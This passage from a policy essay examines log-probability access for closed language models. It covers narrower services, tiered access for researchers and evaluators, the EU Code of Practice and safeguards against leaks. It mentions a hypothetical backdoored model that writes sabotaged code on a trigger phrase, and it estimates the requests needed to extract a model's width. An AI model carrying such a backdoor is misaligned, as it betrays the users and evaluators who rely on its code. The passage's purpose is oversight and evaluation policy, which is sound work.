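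A limit of 300 different labels per account would also keep each customer well below the model's width. But 14 accounts with *billing* as a common label could combine their results. OpenAI's Decisions API already returns probabilities for a developer's own list of choices. How much such a service reveals depends on how closely its values follow the token probabilities and how precisely it reports them.

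### Confidence scores and text scoring

A provider could instead return one score for the whole reply, estimating the probability that the reply is correct. Calculating the score from several hidden chains of reasoning would make it more informative than the final token's log-probability. An attacker would struggle to reconstruct token probabilities from it, but a distiller could use it to discard bad replies. Customers couldn't use it to score sentences of their own. They could check its calibration on labelled examples, but would have to repeat the check whenever the provider changed the method.

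For linguists, a service could return the total log-probability of a submitted text without the values for each token. The total would be enough for comparing minimal pairs and for the contamination test that compares a benchmark's original order with shuffled ones. However, users could still work out the individual values with two requests. For example, the totals for "The archer released the" and "The archer released the arrow" differ by the log-probability of *arrow*.

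### The least disclosure for each use

For each use, the table shows the lowest of the four ordinary levels of disclosure that would suffice, and whether a narrower service could replace it. It assumes that the model answers without hidden reasoning, except in uses that involve reasoning.

| Use | Least disclosure needed | Possible narrower service |
|---|---|---|
| Flag doubtful replies | Sampled-token values | One confidence score per reply |
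| Stop weak chains of reasoning early | Sampled-token values for the reasoning | Filtering by the provider |
| Classify with a few common labels | Top-k | Relative probabilities of fixed labels |
| Average a grader's marks from 1 to 5 | Top-k | Relative probabilities of the five marks |
| Track changes in a served model | Top-k | Values for a few fixed prompts |
| Classify with rare or multi-token labels | Prompt scoring | Relative probabilities of fixed labels |
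| Compare minimal pairs or shuffled benchmarks | Prompt scoring | One total per text |
| Measure the probability of a specified harmful reply | Prompt scoring | One total per reply |
| Measure each word's surprisal or run Min-K% | Prompt scoring | None |
| Run Min-K%++ | Full distribution | None |
| Identify a model by its output space | Full distribution | Values for slightly more tokens than the model's width |

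## Tiered access for researchers and auditors

Surprisal studies and some membership tests need log-probabilities, and no narrower service can replace them. A provider that withholds these values from the public could still give them to selected researchers and auditors. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the general approach, in which the developer keeps control of the model, usually by running it on its own servers, and sets rules for who can use it and how.

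Shevlane divides the rules for accessing a model into two kinds. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering the model or building a copy that lacks the use controls. Access to GPT-3 was an early example of use controls, because OpenAI approved both the users and the applications they built.

Providing access through an interface gives a developer finer control than releasing part of a model's software. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that produced its text, because its replies were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, while others couldn't use it at all. Shevlane argues that an interface lets the developer allow some uses, forbid others and change the rules later.

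Log-probabilities are difficult to handle with tiered access. They are part of what makes the model useful, but a large enough collection also reveals facts about its design. A provider that closes a user's account can't take back the values the user has already saved.

### A research interface

Bucknall and Trager proposed a research interface with five features beyond ordinary sampling: output logits with a choice of sampling methods, stable versions, fine-tuning, model families, and more information about each model. Models in a family differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning.

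The features are more useful together. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether post-training damaged a closed model's calibration. Logits would show the probability the model assigned to each answer, and a model family would include the version from before post-training. Stable versions would let others repeat the measurement, and fine-tuning would let the researcher test whether a particular kind of training causes the damage. With logits from the finished model alone, the researcher could measure poor calibration but couldn't trace it to post-training.

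Bucknall and Trager left out access to weights and activations because they considered it too sensitive while the methods that use them were still immature. They would reserve the more sensitive features for researchers the company trusts, perhaps under confidentiality agreements, and give each project only the access it needs. A board independent of the company's own research would decide on individual requests. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that someone would have to settle what counts as research and who belongs in each tier. Confidentiality could also prevent researchers from publishing results that depend on sensitive information.

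### Three levels for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Time | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text, chains of thought, copies from different stages of training, versions with fewer safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
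| AL2 | Log-probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, responses of safety filters | At least 20 business days | A model with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full logits, activations and gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues put log-probabilities in the middle access level, AL2, because these values make estimates more precise but can expose details such as the model's width. They think companies could offer AL2 now without significant security risks. The extraction experiments described earlier support this view for log-probabilities.

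However, their definition covers the log-probabilities of output tokens without specifying how many candidates the evaluator would see or whether the interface would score text the evaluator supplies. Evaluators need that scoring to measure the probability of a specified harmful reply. The number of candidates also determines how much AL3 would add. Full logits contain far more information than a top-20 list, but only one constant more than a complete set of log-probabilities.

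Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation period. Charnock and colleagues report that two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Measuring a one-in-100,000 probability to within 10% requires 10 million samples, which would take more than 11 days to collect at ten replies per second. Prompt scoring would avoid that delay when the evaluator wants the probability of a fixed reply, though designing the test would still take time.

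Charnock and colleagues draw on Casper and colleagues (2024), who argue that black-box access is too weak for rigorous audits. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so their results depend on which ones they choose. Black-box methods have also been unreliable at finding backdoors. For example, a model might write sabotaged code only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and an evaluator who didn't know the phrase could send a million ordinary prompts and find nothing wrong.

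With log-probabilities, the evaluator could see whether changing a prompt made sabotage slightly more likely, but would have to try each change separately. Gradients would let the evaluator estimate the effects of many changes at once, so the argument supports AL3 more strongly than AL2. Most of the evidence for such methods comes from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

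### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, describes how they can comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers.

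The chapter requires signatories to give evaluation teams "adequate access" to a model. This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)". Log-probabilities plausibly count as raw outputs. Independent external evaluators are entitled to the same access. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is a suitable period for most evaluations. A company does not need external evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

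The words "as appropriate" leave the right to logits uncertain. Under the Code's glossary, a list that follows "including" is a minimum, so a signatory should provide logits whenever an evaluation needs them. But the Code doesn't explain how to settle disagreements about whether an evaluation needs them, and it tells companies to consider the security risks of deeper access.

Charnock and colleagues interpret "appropriate" through three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. They match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, which makes AL1 the minimum and puts log-probabilities above that minimum. This reasonably describes what companies were doing, but the Code names activations, gradients and logits in the same clause and doesn't reserve any of them for a higher level. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a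 comparison of eight developers, lists logits as an example of adequate access in its summary of the clause. An evaluator whose method needs log-probabilities therefore has a stronger claim to them than the three levels suggest. Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code is open to interpretation.

After a model's release, Measure 3.5 of the Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. Evaluators must also get its chains of thought, if available, and a version with the fewest safety measures. The measure doesn't mention logits, so evaluators have a weaker claim to log-probabilities after release than before it. The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models, including by obtaining access to them, began on 2 August 2026, according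 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Audits of whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover a company as well as its models. Auditors would use internal records and staff interviews to examine information security, internal use of unreleased models and how the company makes safety decisions.

Their four assurance levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas Charnock and colleagues' levels describe what an evaluator receives. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Log-probabilities for every token would not be enough on their own to support a high assurance level,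 because they contain no information about who can copy the weights or whether managers ignored a warning.

Log-probabilities would be more useful for keeping an audit up to date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the conditions they were based on change, and recommend automated monitoring of the public interface. An auditor could use the log-probability tracking described earlier to detect changes to the service, and then investigate whether those changes affected safety.

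### Safeguards from application to result

Suppose a university group wants a closed model's log-probabilities for 10,000 harmful replies, to estimate how likely the model is to produce each one. The provider or an independent organisation would first vet the group. The Code requires external evaluators to have relevant expertise and good information security, and to agree to protect confidential information. A contract would then set out what the group may do, what it must keep secret and when it may publish. Tlaie and Farrell recommend clear penalties for disclosure but warn that contracts should not weaken whistleblower protections.

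The group's account should have only the permissions the project needs. For example, it could receive prompt scores but not set logit biases, and it could expire automatically when the project ends. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides access in a similar way among a company's own auditors. General auditors would see policies and financial records, and only technical specialists could examine model weights or records of security incidents.

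A limit on requests can allow this project while blocking an attempt to extract the model's width. If the interface returns only the log-probabilities of the submitted tokens, the project takes 10,000 requests, while finding a width of 4,096 would take about 18 million. The attacker needs log-probabilities for some 4,200 tokens after each of 4,200 prompts, and each request gives one of them. A limit of 100,000 requests would let the group run its experiment ten times and still stop the attack. It would also allow small-scale distillation, but ordinary text access already does.

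The provider would also log the account's activity so that it could investigate a leak. This conflicts with the evaluators' independence, because a provider that reads their prompts could train its model to pass the test. The Code forbids signatories from storing or analysing inputs and outputs from external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. Without that permission, the provider might have to log only the time and number of requests.

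Evaluators can do more sensitive work in a clean room, a controlled environment from which they can't remove data. Gomez and colleagues describe a remote desktop with no outside network connection and the clipboard, external drives and screen capture disabled. For the most sensitive material, evaluators would have to visit the company. These measures suit work on weights or activations but are probably excessive for a few thousand log-probabilities.

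The provider can also run the calculation itself and return only the result. Bucknall and Trager cite a proposal by OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, in which auditors write their program using mock data and a mock model, and the program then runs on the real system. A linguist could submit 1,000 minimal pairs this way and learn that the model preferred the grammatical sentence in 912 of them. That count can take only 1,001 values, so it reveals very little about the model's design. The service would need a minimum number of pairs per request, because someone who submitted pairs one at a time could learn the result of every comparison.

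This protection makes the research harder. The linguist can't see whether most of the 88 errors involve the same verb unless the program was written to report it, and has to trust that the provider ran the program on the right model. In principle, the provider could prove this without revealing the model by using a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof. Tlaie and Farrell are unsure whether such proofs can work for the largest models. They have the same doubt about secure hardware, though they find it more promising. They think computing directly on encrypted data is far from ready.

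### What companies have granted

Public reports show that companies have given some evaluators more access than ordinary customers get. The examples below come from Charnock et al. and Gomez et al.

| Evaluator | Access |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute | Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, for less than a week |
| Apollo Research | The hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with a limit on the rate of requests |
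| METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities | A statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results |
| UK and US government institutes | Several versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, with filter scores and known weaknesses |

None of these examples includes log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues classify them as state-of-the-art access because companies have provided them before, but they cite an OpenAI source from 2023, when ordinary customers could still get log-probabilities from OpenAI's main models. They name no programme that gives log-probabilities to evaluators of a current closed model. This is only weak evidence that no such programme exists, because companies usually grant special access through individual contracts, and Brundage and colleagues point out that the public rarely sees the terms.

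If OpenAI withholds log-probabilities to keep its models' reasoning secret, that reason doesn't apply to an evaluator like Apollo, which can already read the reasoning. Such an evaluator could also use log-probabilities for the reasoning tokens, which a customer who sees only the final answer could not.

### Who chooses the evaluators

A company that decides who receives log-probabilities can favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. For example, an expert who wants to measure how much of a novel a model has memorised would be requesting access from a company that the novelist might sue. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication even after granting access.

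Measure 3.5 limits this power for testing after release. Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules for responsible testing. Outside exceptional cases, they can't delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. Published criteria make an unfair rejection easier to challenge, but the signatory still applies them and chooses how many evaluators to admit.

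The board that Bucknall and Trager suggest might still belong to the company, so they also propose an independent organisation that could act as a gatekeeper between developers and researchers. A government institute could perhaps do this, since two such institutes already have confidential access to companies' safeguards. Bucknall and Trager warn that an independent gatekeeper could make it harder to enter the field or give the leading companies even more power.

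Gatekeepers and auditors also need to be independent. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also want a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees may still hesitate to criticise them, so the paper calls for other ways to pay for audits.

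A legal right of access would depend less on a company's goodwill. Tlaie and Farrell point out that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires audits of very large online platforms, with access to all the relevant data. The access terms in the AI Code are narrower because they are meant for assessing systemic risks. They could help someone measuring how often a model assists with a cyberattack, but a linguist or a novelist would struggle to rely on them. A company that hasn't signed the Code can also try to show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act.

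### Small groups, leaks and ordinary users

Vetting favours established institutions. The Code suggests that members of an evaluation team might have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a recognised evaluation method of their own, or three years' work in the field. These are examples, not requirements, but a student or small charity would struggle to match them and also pay for secure computers. Free access, which the Code requires for testing after release, removes only part of the cost. Running calculations on the provider's computers would help more, because researchers who never receive the sensitive values don't need an expensive system to protect them.

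Each additional account adds another password or access key that could leak. If each of 100 accounts had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Tlaie and Farrell give hypothetical examples, such as an evaluator storing login details in an unsecured place or falling for a fake email. The damage would depend on what the account could do. A thief who took over the university group's account could make at most 100,000 requests before reaching the account's limit, and could not download the weights. An account that allowed fine-tuning or removed the model's safeguards would be much more dangerous, so a provider could reasonably give more people access to log-probabilities than to the rest of AL2.

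Researcher-only access does little for a business that needs a confidence score for each customer request. The business might benefit indirectly if researchers used log-probabilities to learn which text-only scores work best for a closed model and published the results. But it would still have to use those scores, pay for repeated sampling or choose a provider that returns log-probabilities to everyone.

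A provider could create a further tier for ordinary businesses, which would get top-k log-probabilities if they proved their identity and accepted a limit on requests. Shevlane's idea of structured access is not restricted to researchers, and OpenAI once approved GPT-3's commercial users individually. The identity checks would have to be strict, because Anthropic found fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns against Claude. Strict checks take time and paperwork, which a large company can handle more easily than a developer working alone.
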